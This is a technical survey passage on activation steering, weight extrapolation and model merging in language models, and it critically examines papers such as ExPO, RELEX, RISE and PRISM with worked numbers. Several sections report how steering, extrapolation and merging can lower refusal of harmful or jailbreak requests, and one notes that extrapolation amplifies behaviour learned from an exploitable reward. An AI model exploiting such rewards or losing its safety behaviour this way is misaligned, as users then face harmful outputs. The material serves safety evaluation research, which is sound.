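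A support gate would turn steering off when a prompt's activations are too far from those used to build the vector. This suits cases where a vector tuned on ordinary requests is applied to adversarial text. In Goyal and Daumé's Llama example, steering lowered safety on adversarial requests from 0.55 to 0.27, and a perfect gate would only restore the unsteered level. The same vector also raised the share of harmless requests answered from 0.43 to 0.58 on a second benchmark, whose prompts did not come from the data used to build the vector. A gate strict enough to turn steering off for unfamiliar attacks could also turn it off for many of those harmless requests, losing some of the gain.

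A gate also doesn't check the activation that steering produces. Both B activations in the small network were in the data used to build the vector, so a gate based on that data would allow steering for both, and the silent unit would still become active for the first at α = 1. A gate and a cap therefore address different failures. Combining them is reasonable, but developers would still have to test the combination at the strength they intend to use.

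## Extrapolating a model's weights

Weight extrapolation sets λ above 1 in the formula $\theta_\lambda = \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$, which continues the straight line from the starting model's weights past the trained model's. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than the trained one, whereas mixing two models token by token requires running both. For rewards, the λ formula gives the objective for which the extrapolated model is optimal. There is no such formula for weights, because a network's outputs depend on its weights in a complicated way. The support for going past λ = 1 therefore comes from a local argument about slopes and from experiments.

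### The first-order argument

Let Ω(θ) be the quality of a model with weights θ, by whatever measure the developer cares about. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, introduced the method as ExPO, the baseline in the distillation experiments above. They justify it with a first-order approximation around the trained model:

$$\Omega(\theta_\lambda) \approx \Omega(\theta_1) + (\lambda-1)\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)\cdot(\theta_1-\theta_0).$$

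The dot product is the slope of quality along the line at λ = 1. If it is positive, a small enough step past the trained model improves quality. Zheng and colleagues expect a positive slope because training raised quality but probably stopped short of the peak because of the KL penalty and a sparse reward signal.

If training has reached the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty, the proxy reward used in training is still increasing at λ = 1. At that point, any small change in the weights changes the reward and the penalty by the same amount. Moving further along the line increases the KL divergence, so it must also increase the reward. If the two models are close, the reward rises with λ at a rate of about 2β times the divergence. This argument applies only to the proxy reward, and people's opinion of the model may already be falling at λ = 1.

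Curvature limits how far the approximation holds. Suppose quality along the line follows either 10λ − 3λ² (curve A) or 10λ − 6λ² (curve B).

| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 0 | 4.25 | 7 | 8.25 | 8 | 3 |
| Curve B | 0 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 | −4 | −24 |

On curve A, the slope at λ = 1 is 4, so the approximation predicts 11 at λ = 2 and 15 at λ = 3, far above the real values. On curve B, quality peaks at λ = 0.83, so any extrapolation lowers it. Training improved the model in both cases, so comparing the trained model with the starting one can't show which curve applies. Training can overshoot a peak because it doesn't maximise Ω itself and doesn't follow this straight line.

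The weight change also contains everything else that training altered. Suppose politeness training raised the share of replies that promise a forbidden refund from 0.1% to 0.5%, and that the log-odds of such a promise change linearly with λ. The share would then be 1.1% at λ = 1.5 and 11% at λ = 3. A test of 200 replies from the trained model would contain one such promise on average and would often contain none.

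### Twelve open chat models

Zheng and colleagues tested ExPO on twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights. Other groups had trained these models with human or AI preferences, and had also published the fine-tuned models they started from. For each pair of models, Zheng and colleagues tried up to five values of λ between 1.1 and 1.5 on a set of development prompts. They kept the value that scored highest with a reward model that had not been used to train any of the twelve.

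The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a GPT-4 baseline. GPT-4 tends to choose longer responses, so the benchmark also reports a win rate corrected for length. The table gives the gains in percentage points for five of the models.

| Model | λ chosen | Gain in raw win rate | Gain after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | 1.5 | 10.1 | 2.4 |
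| InternLM2-7B | 1.5 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 1.5 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Starling-7B-beta | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Over all twelve models, the average gain was 4.4 points before the correction and 2.1 after it, so about half of the apparent improvement came from length. The corrected gain was positive for every model, which is fairly good evidence that many published models had stopped short of the peak. But for seven of the twelve, the chosen λ was 1.5, the highest value tried, so the experiment doesn't show where those models would start to get worse.

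Effects on other abilities varied a lot. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, six models improved and six declined. Zephyr-7B-beta rose from 11.4% to 27.3%, while a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights fell from 67.3% to 59.6%, even though its length-corrected win rate had risen by 1.8 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, rose for all twelve models, by 0.1 to 4.7 points. The average over six such benchmarks rose slightly overall, so it does not show the Llama model's loss.

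### Less training, larger λ

Zheng and colleagues tested how the training that produces the weight change affects extrapolation. They used direct preference optimization to train the same 7-billion-weight model on different shares of 61,000 comparisons, then searched for the best λ for each share. The starting model's length-corrected win rate was 8.7%.

| Share of data used | Win rate at λ = 1 | λ chosen | Win rate at that λ |
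|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 26 | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 9 | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 3.5 | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 1.5 | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 1.3 | 20.2% |

With a fifth of the data, extrapolation beat full training by 4 points. The chosen λ varies by a factor of 20, but multiplying it by the share of data used gives values between 0.6 and 1.3. This suggests that a large λ mostly makes up for a short training run. Whether a λ of 3 is a cautious or reckless choice therefore depends on how far training had already gone.

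More data did not always give a better direction. Zheng and colleagues think the model trained on 40% of the data had learned to write longer responses as a shortcut. GPT-4 had labelled the comparisons, and the responses it preferred averaged 319 tokens, against 277 for those it rejected. For the 40% model, even a λ slightly above 1 made responses much longer without a lasting gain in reward. Similarly, training on 20% of the data with a higher learning rate or more passes raised the trained model's score somewhat but lowered the best score from extrapolation. The checkpoint that scores best at λ = 1 may therefore not be the best one to extrapolate from.

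Each search over λ used about 1,000 development prompts. Training the 5% model further on that data raised its reward by 0.20, while extrapolation raised it by 1.66. This comparison somewhat favours ExPO, because the same reward model chose λ and then scored the result. The search also brought the chosen λ inside the fitted range for that reward and those prompts.

### Which pairs of models work

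ExPO failed on every other kind of pair that Zheng and colleagues tried, with λ between 1.1 and 1.5. Extrapolating between two Mistral chat models with different base models easily led to collapse. Extrapolating between two versions of OpenChat with a common base, or between two versions of Google's Gemma, gave no benefit. In these cases, quality may peak somewhere between the two models, as on curve B, even if the second is better than the first.

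Extrapolation can fail even when one model was trained directly from the other. Extrapolating from a base Mistral model through its instruction-tuned version made responses worse. Instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, and moving the weights further in that direction doesn't necessarily produce answers people prefer.

The same problem appears outside language models. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) extrapolated from a model that generates realistic traffic and one that generates dangerous traffic. Rewards dropped sharply outside the range between the two models, but adding multiples of learned preference vectors was much more stable.

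An exception comes from code generation. *Correctness vs Efficiency* extrapolated between two models trained by reinforcement learning with program checkers of different strictness. As λ rose from −0.5 to 1.5, the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat, but fewer programs failed by exceeding time or memory limits and more failed by giving wrong answers. A developer who tracked only the solve rate would have missed this change.

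### Nearly straight training paths

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then uses each solution's number to adjust the probability of every token in that solution.

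*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* followed the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model through such training and fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, exceeded 0.7 for more than 70% of the weights that changed at all. Across twelve runs with various models, datasets and algorithms, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87, compared with 0.43 for a run of supervised fine-tuning. A random walk with no trend has an average R² of about 0.44.

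The log-probabilities of tokens also changed almost linearly. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while tokens in calculations changed little.

The paper's explanation is that the scores for each step are noisy. A correct step gets a negative score if a later mistake makes the answer wrong, and a wrong step gets a positive one if the model recovers. Most of these errors cancel over many updates, leaving a slow drift in the direction that successful solutions share. The paper proves a version of this for models that stay close to their starting weights. It also rules out low learning rates, the usual optimiser and earlier fine-tuning as causes. Adding random noise to supervised fine-tuning raised its median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, which supports the explanation, but much of the gap to RLVR remains.

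A linear fit with a high R² can still extrapolate poorly. For example, a line fitted to the first 300 steps of a quantity that grows with the square root of time has an R² of 0.96 but is 54% too high at step 900. Testing the extrapolated model directly gives better evidence. The paper extrapolated from the weights at steps 0 and 300 and found that scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, peaked near step 900 (λ = 3) and then declined. It attributes the decline to errors in the estimated slopes, which λ multiplies along with the slopes.

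Extrapolating the logits instead, using the token rule that was applied to rewards, gave an average score of 46.7% across three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, compared with 44.8% for real training. The paper reports this as a 4.2% improvement, which is a relative figure. The largest relative gain was in coding, where the score rose from 17.9% to 19.8%. But ordinary training scored between 27% and 29% on the same coding benchmark in the paper's other comparison, so the extrapolated model seems to have recovered only a little of an earlier loss.

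The errors stay smaller if real training resumes before they build up. The paper alternated between training for a number of steps and extending the resulting weight change in a straight line. In one schedule, each cycle had 20 real steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, which is λ = 6 relative to the cycle's starting point. With this schedule, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training, a speed-up of 6.1 times. To reach 40%, the paper used a gentler schedule of 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps, which gave a speed-up of 1.6 times.

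Taking larger training steps doesn't work as well. Raising the learning rate tenfold cut the AIME score from 42% to 32%, because it amplified the noise in each update before that noise could cancel. Resuming training brings back the answer checker, so training can correct mistakes that lower the reward. However, changes that the checker doesn't score can still accumulate from cycle to cycle.

### Extending one direction per matrix

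Two checkpoints give a noisy estimate of where training is heading. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses every checkpoint from early in a run. Its method, RELEX, finds the single direction that accounts for most of each weight matrix's change so far. It then fits a line to the matrix's position along that direction over time and extends it to a later step. For most matrices, the fit has an R² above 0.98.

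Three Qwen models were trained for 500 steps on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Using only the first 15% to 20% of those steps, RELEX scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4%, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% for full training. ExPO scored 67.7%, 82.7% and 85.5% using the same steps.

Longer extrapolation was far less predictable. The table gives MATH accuracy when RELEX had seen only the first 50 or 125 steps.

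| Model (start, after 500 real steps) | Steps seen | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (48.2, 71.5) | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (64.0, 85.5) | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B (73.9, 88.5) | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

Qwen3-8B extrapolated from 50 steps scored well at step 500 but much worse than the untrained model at step 1,000. Extrapolating from more steps fixed this for Qwen3-8B but made Qwen3-4B worse, so the effect went in opposite directions for two models of the same family. All three models had declined by step 1,000, although the abstract mentions extrapolating from 50 steps to 1,000 "with continued improvement". The headline scores at step 500 are also slightly inflated, because each uses the observation window that did best for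 that model in the sweep.

Wei and colleagues also fitted a cubic curve instead of a line. A cubic always fits the observed steps at least as well, since a line is a special case of a cubic. After 75 observed steps, the cubic extrapolation scored 66.9% at step 100, 17.8% at step 200 and 0.2% at step 300, compared with 70.1% for the linear extrapolation at step 300.

An appendix compares the extrapolated weights with those that real training reached. The change predicted for step 500 from 75 observed steps was, on average, 2.7 times as large as the real change, and the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.35. If both averages applied to a single matrix, the prediction would include about 95% of the real change (2.7 × 0.35) plus a perpendicular change 2.5 times as large as the real one. This may be why the two models score almost the same on MATH. Their similar scores are weak evidence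 that they behave alike elsewhere, because most of the extrapolated change did not occur in real training.

### Weights or outputs

Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, describe extrapolating outputs as a first-order approximation of extrapolating weights. Let f(θ) be the logits that a model with weights θ produces for some text. Weight extrapolation computes $f(\theta_0 + \lambda\,\Delta\theta)$, and output extrapolation computes $f(\theta_0) + \lambda\,\Delta f$, where Δθ and Δf are the changes from the starting model to the trained one. The results are identical if f is linear. Otherwise they agree at λ = 0 and λ = 1, and to second order they differ by

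$$\frac{\lambda(\lambda-1)}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta,$$

where H contains the second derivatives of f. The multiplier is 0.12 at λ = 1.2 and 3 at λ = 3, which is 25 times as large.

Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, and training raises both weights from 1 to 1.2, so the output rises from 1 to 1.44. At λ = 3, extrapolating the weights gives 1.6 each and an output of 2.56, while extrapolating the output directly gives 2.32. At λ = 5, extrapolating the weights gives an output of 4, and extrapolating the output gives 3.2.

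The approximation doesn't show whether it is better to extrapolate the weights or the logits. In Wei and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, extrapolating the weights from two checkpoints gave 70.4% on MATH, and extrapolating the logits gave 64.9%. In RISE, neither method was consistently better.

RISE uses extrapolated models only during training. After each round of RLVR, Li and colleagues extrapolate from an earlier version of the model through the current one, then train the current model towards the extrapolated model's token probabilities. The extrapolation factor λ starts at 1.2 and declines to 1 by the end of training. Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 62.7% with RISE and 60.0% with RLVR alone, while OLMo3-7B averaged 56.4% and 47.6%, respectively.

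They then removed one component at a time. Adopting the extrapolated weights without the distillation step gave 60.3% on Qwen3-8B, hardly better than RLVR alone. Removing the checked rewards was much worse. Within 60 steps, accuracy on one benchmark fell to 2.4% and responses grew until they hit the length limit, because each round amplified the model's own previous change with nothing to correct its direction. Checked rewards are a safeguard only if they are sound, and Li and colleagues warn that extrapolation will amplify whatever a model learns from a reward it can exploit.

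They also measured how the usable range of λ changes during training by extrapolating from the original Qwen3-1.7B through checkpoints of an ordinary RLVR run. At step 50, λ = 2 raised the AIME 2024 score by 7.3 points. At step 100, the same λ lowered it by 15 points, and at step 200 even λ = 1.5 lowered it by 7.7 points. Values up to 1.2 never lowered the score. Yet the best result in *Linear Dynamics* came from λ = 3 at step 300, on the same competition and with a model of similar size. A λ that is safe in one training run is therefore poor evidence of what is safe in another run, or at a later checkpoint of the same run.

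### Opposite fine-tunes and side effects

Contrastive weight steering is meant to isolate one behaviour before scaling it. A developer fine-tunes one copy of a model towards the behaviour and another towards its opposite, subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's, and adds a multiple of the difference to the starting model's weights. Changes that both copies share cancel in the subtraction. If the developer trains a polite copy and a rude copy on equally short replies, the difference should contain little that shortens replies. But if the polite examples also include more refunds than the rude ones, the tendency to grant refunds remains in the difference and grows with the multiplier.

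Adding the difference once to the starting model gives a model that no training run produced, although adding it once to the rude copy gives exactly the polite copy. A multiplier of 1 is therefore only a convention here, as with a steering vector, and doesn't mark a trained endpoint in the usual sense.

The closest measurements are in *Why Steering Works*. Xu and colleagues scaled weight edits to strengthen behaviours that included power-seeking and psychopathic answers, and found that utility, a form of competence, fell in the same models. However, they strengthened the unsafe behaviours on purpose, so the result doesn't show whether extrapolating a change in helpfulness or mathematics makes a model less safe by accident.

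How much a weight change affects unrelated behaviour depends on the training that produced it. In *OPDArena*, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and measured how far its token predictions shifted on mathematics and on seven general benchmarks. They measured the shift with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The shift on general text was 43% as large as the shift on mathematics with supervised fine-tuning, and 7% as large with RLVR. With RLVR, there is therefore less change in unrelated behaviour for extrapolation to amplify, at least on benchmarks like these.

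None of the seven benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The experiments on RELEX, RISE and linear training paths don't test this either, since they cover mathematics, science, coding, instruction-following and agent tasks. The closest to a safety test of an ordinary extrapolated model is TruthfulQA in the ExPO experiments, but it measures factual accuracy. Zheng and colleagues call additional safety training essential before deployment. If a developer did that training and then extrapolated, the safety results at λ = 1 would come from a different model than the one released.

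## Merging models that were never trained together

If no training run included a particular combination of changes, a merge that combines them is unsupervised, even when every coefficient lies between 0 and 1. Merging the polite and brief customer-service models is an example. Such merges often work, but whether a particular one does depends on how the changes interact, which was not tested in the separate training runs.

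### How two good changes can make a bad model

Suppose customers find 20% of the starting model's replies unsatisfactory. Politeness training alone cuts this to 14%, and so does brevity training alone. A model with both changes spends its few words on thanks and leaves out the answer. If $a$ and $b$ are the coefficients of the politeness and brevity task vectors, the percentage of unsatisfactory replies might be

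$$L(a,b) = 20 - 6a - 6b + 15ab.$$

| Politeness, a | Brevity, b | Unsatisfactory replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 14% |
| 0 | 1 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.75% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 17.6% |

The interaction term, 15ab, is zero whenever either coefficient is zero, so it has no effect on either trained model, and testing those two models would not reveal it. Adding both changes in full gives a worse model than the starting one. Averaging the two trained models (0.5 each) gives a model that is better than the starting one but worse than either of them, so linear mode connectivity fails here.

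In a real network, the interaction comes from the curvature of the loss. To second order it equals $ab\,\tau_1^\top H \tau_2$, where τ₁ and τ₂ are the task vectors and H contains the second derivatives of the loss at the starting model. The interaction can be large even when the task vectors are orthogonal. If one vector changes only the first weight and the other changes only the second, their dot product is zero, but the loss may still depend on the product of those two weights.

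Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why small changes are safer to merge. The loss of the average of two models exceeds the average of their losses by at most

$$\frac{C}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2,$$

where C limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the possible damage. The bound is less reassuring than it looks for models trained on different tasks, because the brief model may already do badly on the polite model's task, which raises the average of the two losses.

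### Task arithmetic

Ilharco and colleagues introduced the practice of adding task vectors in 2022 and called it task arithmetic. To combine several, they used one shared coefficient:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i.$$

They tried λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and chose the value that did best on held-out data. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 were close to the best in many cases, but the best value varied enough that they recommend tuning it each time. In the invented example, the best shared coefficient is also in this range, at 0.4, because the benefits grow in proportion to λ while the interaction grows with λ². This is a plausible explanation for the low values in the experiments, though they didn't test it.

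A low coefficient doesn't always mean that the merge is an average. With two task vectors, λ = 0.5 gives exactly the average of the two trained models. With eight task vectors, λ = 0.3 gives

$$\theta = 0.3\sum_i \theta_i - 1.4\,\theta_0,$$

which lies outside the set of averages, since the starting model's weight is negative. The merge is then an extrapolation even by the ordinary geometric definition.

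A single image classifier trained on all eight tasks together kept 99.4% of the specialists' accuracy, while the best eight-task merge kept 91.2%. Higher learning rates also hurt merged models more than they hurt the specialists, so a developer who tunes the specialists separately may choose a learning rate that makes them merge badly.

Negative coefficients remove an ability instead of adding one. With the largest image model, subtracting a task vector cut average accuracy on the unwanted task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general benchmark, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size in each layer cut accuracy on the unwanted task only to 60.9%, so most of the drop came from the task vector's direction rather than its size.

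Positive and negative coefficients can also be combined into an analogy. To teach a classifier to recognise kings without training it on pictures of kings, Ilharco and colleagues added the task vectors for queens and men and subtracted the one for women. Accuracy on 50 pictures of kings rose from 0% to 100%. The 0% is somewhat artificial, because they labelled the new category "something", which has no particular connection to kings. The gain was much smaller on a more ordinary problem, judging whether Yelp reviews were positive without labelled Yelp data. The analogy raised a small language model's accuracy from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for training on labelled Yelp reviews.

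### Models trained on different rewards

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) merged models that differed only in the reward used to train them. In one experiment, they started from a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and trained one copy to write complete summaries and another to write factual ones. They then averaged the copies' weights, using non-negative coefficients that summed to 1. A user can choose the balance between completeness and factuality after training by trying several averages, without a new training run for each one.

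The method relies on a version of linear mode connectivity for rewards. For every reward $R_k$, the merged model must score at least the weighted average of the ingredients' scores:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

Rame and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis that if two models score 2 and 6 on factuality, an equal merge of them will score at least 4. They prove that this holds approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the weights and curve along the same directions. For other cases, they rely on experiments.

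The hypothesis held in their tests on summaries, image captions, image generation and a simulated walking robot. They also compared the merges with models trained directly on different mixtures of the two rewards, measuring how far each set of trade-offs fell short of an ideal point. Merging needed only two training runs, and was slightly worse on news summaries (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). With image generators, giving 10% or 20% of the weight to a model trained on a second aesthetic reward improved the score on the first reward.

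These merges are probably easier than merges across tasks, because all the models being merged started from the same model and were trained on the same kind of input. The condition also covers only measured rewards, so a tendency that neither reward measures, such as refusing harmful requests, could still change at a coefficient where both rewards look fine.

### Tasks that fail under every method

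The failures are much larger when the ingredients learned different tasks. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned eight models with up to 14 billion weights on eight language tasks from a benchmark called GLUE. For each model, they then merged the eight specialists by five methods:

- Linear averaging takes the mean of the weights.
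- Task arithmetic adds the task vectors with a chosen coefficient.
- TIES drops small changes and resolves conflicts where specialists moved a weight in opposite directions.
- DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.
- SLERP interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line.

Averaged over the tasks, the merged models lost 13% to 34% of the specialists' accuracy with every method except DARE, where they lost 21% to 66%. The table shows accuracy on four of the tasks for Qwen2.5-7B.

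| Task | Specialist | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 94.4 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 90.8 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 27.0 | 86.2 |
| Whether two questions are duplicates (QQP) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WNLI) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 43.7 | 21.1 |

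About 63% of the question pairs in QQP are not duplicates, so the merged models probably gave the same answer every time. WNLI has two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The merged models must therefore have been answering in the wrong format or getting the questions systematically wrong, which is more surprising than forgetting the task.

Cao and colleagues found the same pattern with 64 small fine-tunes of another model, Mistral-7B, which they merged in 25 random groups of eight. In two thirds of the groups, the worst task lost more than 30% of its performance, and only one group stayed within 10% of the specialists. In a statistical test on the GLUE results, the task had a very strong effect and the merging method had no significant effect.

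Some combinations seem to fail whatever the method, but a poor method can also ruin a compatible set of tasks. DARE scored zero on film reviews, a task that the other four methods preserved almost perfectly. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, also found little benefit from newer methods. They merged varied sets of fine-tuned models, drawn from twelve for each of four base models, and task arithmetic was the only one of six methods that reliably improved performance.

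To find out what makes tasks incompatible, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of eight specialists from Qwen2.5-3B. Four measures of conflict between task vectors, including cosine similarity and how often the signs differ, did not correlate significantly with the losses. The distance between the specialists' hidden states (their last-layer activations on the same inputs) correlated significantly with them for every merging method except DARE. The pairs are not independent tests, because they share the same eight models. In one group of eight tasks, replacing the most incompatible one cut the worst loss from 71% to 18% with one substitute and to 19% with another.

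### What the theorem proves

The paper also offers a theorem about hidden states. Let Δ be the largest root-mean-square distance between any two specialists' hidden states on the same inputs. Let D be the mean squared distance between the merged model's hidden states and those of the specialist it matches worst. For hidden states with $d$ entries, the smallest achievable D satisfies

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{4} \;\le\; D_{\min} \;\le\; \frac{d}{2(d+1)}\,\Delta^2.$$

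The lower limit follows from the triangle inequality. If two specialists' hidden states are 2 apart, every point is at least 1 away from one of them, so D is at least 1, which is Δ²/4. If three specialists' states are all 2 apart, the centre of the triangle they form is at a squared distance of 1.33 from each corner, which matches the upper limit for $d = 2$. Hidden states in a language model have thousands of entries, so the upper limit is close to Δ²/2. The paper's introduction describes this higher figure as one that no weighted average of the specialists can beat, but that floor is Δ²/4, and the theorem states that some weighted average does at least as well as the higher figure.

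The upper limit assumes linear mode connectivity, meaning here that every weighted average of the specialists has a low training loss. The proof needs a stronger assumption, that averaging the weights also averages the hidden states exactly. A low loss doesn't imply this, because different hidden states can lead to equally good answers. Linear mode connectivity also fits badly with the failures it is meant to explain, since accuracy on WNLI would not have fallen to 20% if every average had a low loss on every task.

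The lower limit doesn't depend on either assumption, but it applies to a model that must imitate every specialist on every input. A user only needs the merged model to match the film-review specialist on film reviews and the pronoun specialist on pronouns. So the distance between hidden states is useful as a warning sign, which the correlations support, but much less useful as a limit on how well merging can work.

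### Predicting and repairing a collapse

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tried to predict merge collapse from the weights alone, which takes minutes and requires no test data. For each weight, they define interference as the variance of the specialists' changes. The coherence ratio is the square of the average change divided by the average of the squared changes.

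| Changes made by two specialists | Interference | Coherence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 0 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 and −3 | 9 | 0 |

If the disagreements were independent noise with variance I, adding K task vectors, each scaled by λ, would disturb a weight by about $\lambda\sqrt{KI}$. Lee and colleagues used this quantity, computed from the average interference, as a score. They set a threshold after nine merges and predicted the outcomes of fourteen more before evaluating them. They counted a merge as destructive if the merged model scored more than 10 points below the starting model on six benchmarks or became very bad at predicting ordinary text.

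The predictions were made in advance, and twelve of the fourteen were correct, but predicting "harmless" every time would have been right nine times. The score identified three of the five destructive merges. Every destructive merge in the paper used Qwen2.5 models, so the threshold's ability to detect destructive merges in other families has hardly been tested.

Disagreement may not be the main cause of destructive merges. Across 22 merges, the average squared size of the changes perfectly separated the destructive cases from the harmless ones, but interference did not. The destructive merges also tended to be more coherent, the opposite of what we would expect if disagreement were the main cause. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that conflict between task vectors predicts little.

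In one of the missed cases, a merge failed even though its two specialists, Qwen's coding model and the instruction-tuned version of that model, had moved in nearly the same direction from the base. Each had a coefficient of 0.25, so the merge was roughly halfway from the base model to the coding model. The benchmark average fell from 68.1 to 39.3. Lee and colleagues merged only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and left the attention layers at their base values, so some of the damage may come from combining changed feed-forward layers with unchanged attention layers.

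To see how further training affects a merge, they also trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the merge averaged 55.4, close to the base model's 56.1. After about another billion tokens at a learning rate five times higher, both specialists were better at predicting text in their own fields, but the merge's average fell to 35.8. The score had correctly predicted this drop, while neither specialist's own results gave any sign of it.

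Their repair, PRISM, first averages the task vectors. Then, in each layer, it removes changes smaller than about six times the standard deviation expected from interference, and shrinks the rest by that threshold. It always keeps at least 0.1% of the weight changes. The table shows results for a merge of Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics and coding specialists on the six benchmarks and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

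| Coefficient for each specialist | Six benchmarks, plain | Six benchmarks, PRISM | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 68.1 | 68.1 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| 0.15 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 83.0 |
| 0.25 | 49.5 | 67.8 | 23.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.35 | 35.1 | 67.9 | 0.2 | 81.8 |
| 0.5 | 28.8 | 64.8 | 0.0 | 65.8 |

The plain merge had lost most of its mathematical ability at a coefficient of 0.25, well inside the range from 0 to 1. PRISM prevents this collapse mostly by changing the model very little. At its default setting, the remaining change is 2.2% of the length of the plain average. Uniformly shrinking the plain average to that length gave 68.1 on the six benchmarks, which is just as good as PRISM.

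The repaired merge also kept little of what the specialists had learned. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the mathematics specialist scored 53.6, the base model 38.2 and the repaired merge 30.2. On HumanEval, a coding test, the coding specialist scored 59.8, the base model 56.7 and the repaired merge 51.2. A different evaluation of the same coding problems was more favourable, with PRISM scoring 65.9 and the base model 62.8. PRISM did not help the two destructive merges that the score missed, because it switches off when few of the changes cancel.

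### Refusal and other safety behaviour

Lee and colleagues tested only capabilities, and they call for separate safety tests before anyone deploys a merged model. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) did measure refusal. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models to specialise in mathematics, code, instruction-following, multilingual text and safety, then merged the five specialists. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark that the merged models refused. It compares merges of specialists trained until their validation loss was lowest with merges of specialists trained five times as long.

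| Method | 2B, lowest loss | 2B, five times as long | 4B, lowest loss | 4B, five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 12.5 | 3.0 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 30.0 | 30.0 | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| TIES | 36.0 | 23.5 | 53.5 | 64.0 |
| DARE with TIES | 37.5 | 45.5 | 53.5 | 61.5 |
| Greedy soup | 12.5 | 2.5 | 23.0 | 7.0 |

Refusal could more than double depending on the method used to merge the same specialists. Averaging gives the safety specialist a coefficient of only 0.2. Greedy soup adds a specialist only if it improves the merged model's validation score, and Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that this can exclude the safety specialist because the score rewards accuracy. Longer training with TIES lowered refusal in the 2-billion-weight model but raised it in the 4-billion-weight one, so the smaller model's result would not have predicted the larger model's.

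They also measured how much the loss rises on the straight line between pairs of specialists. This barrier grew with training but stayed below 0.35, which they consider moderate. Yet averaging lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy on the other four tasks over the same training. Evidently, a five-way average can work poorly even when the barriers between pairs are only moderate.

A merge can also keep one safety behaviour and lose another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They then merged the two copies with equal weights.

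| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
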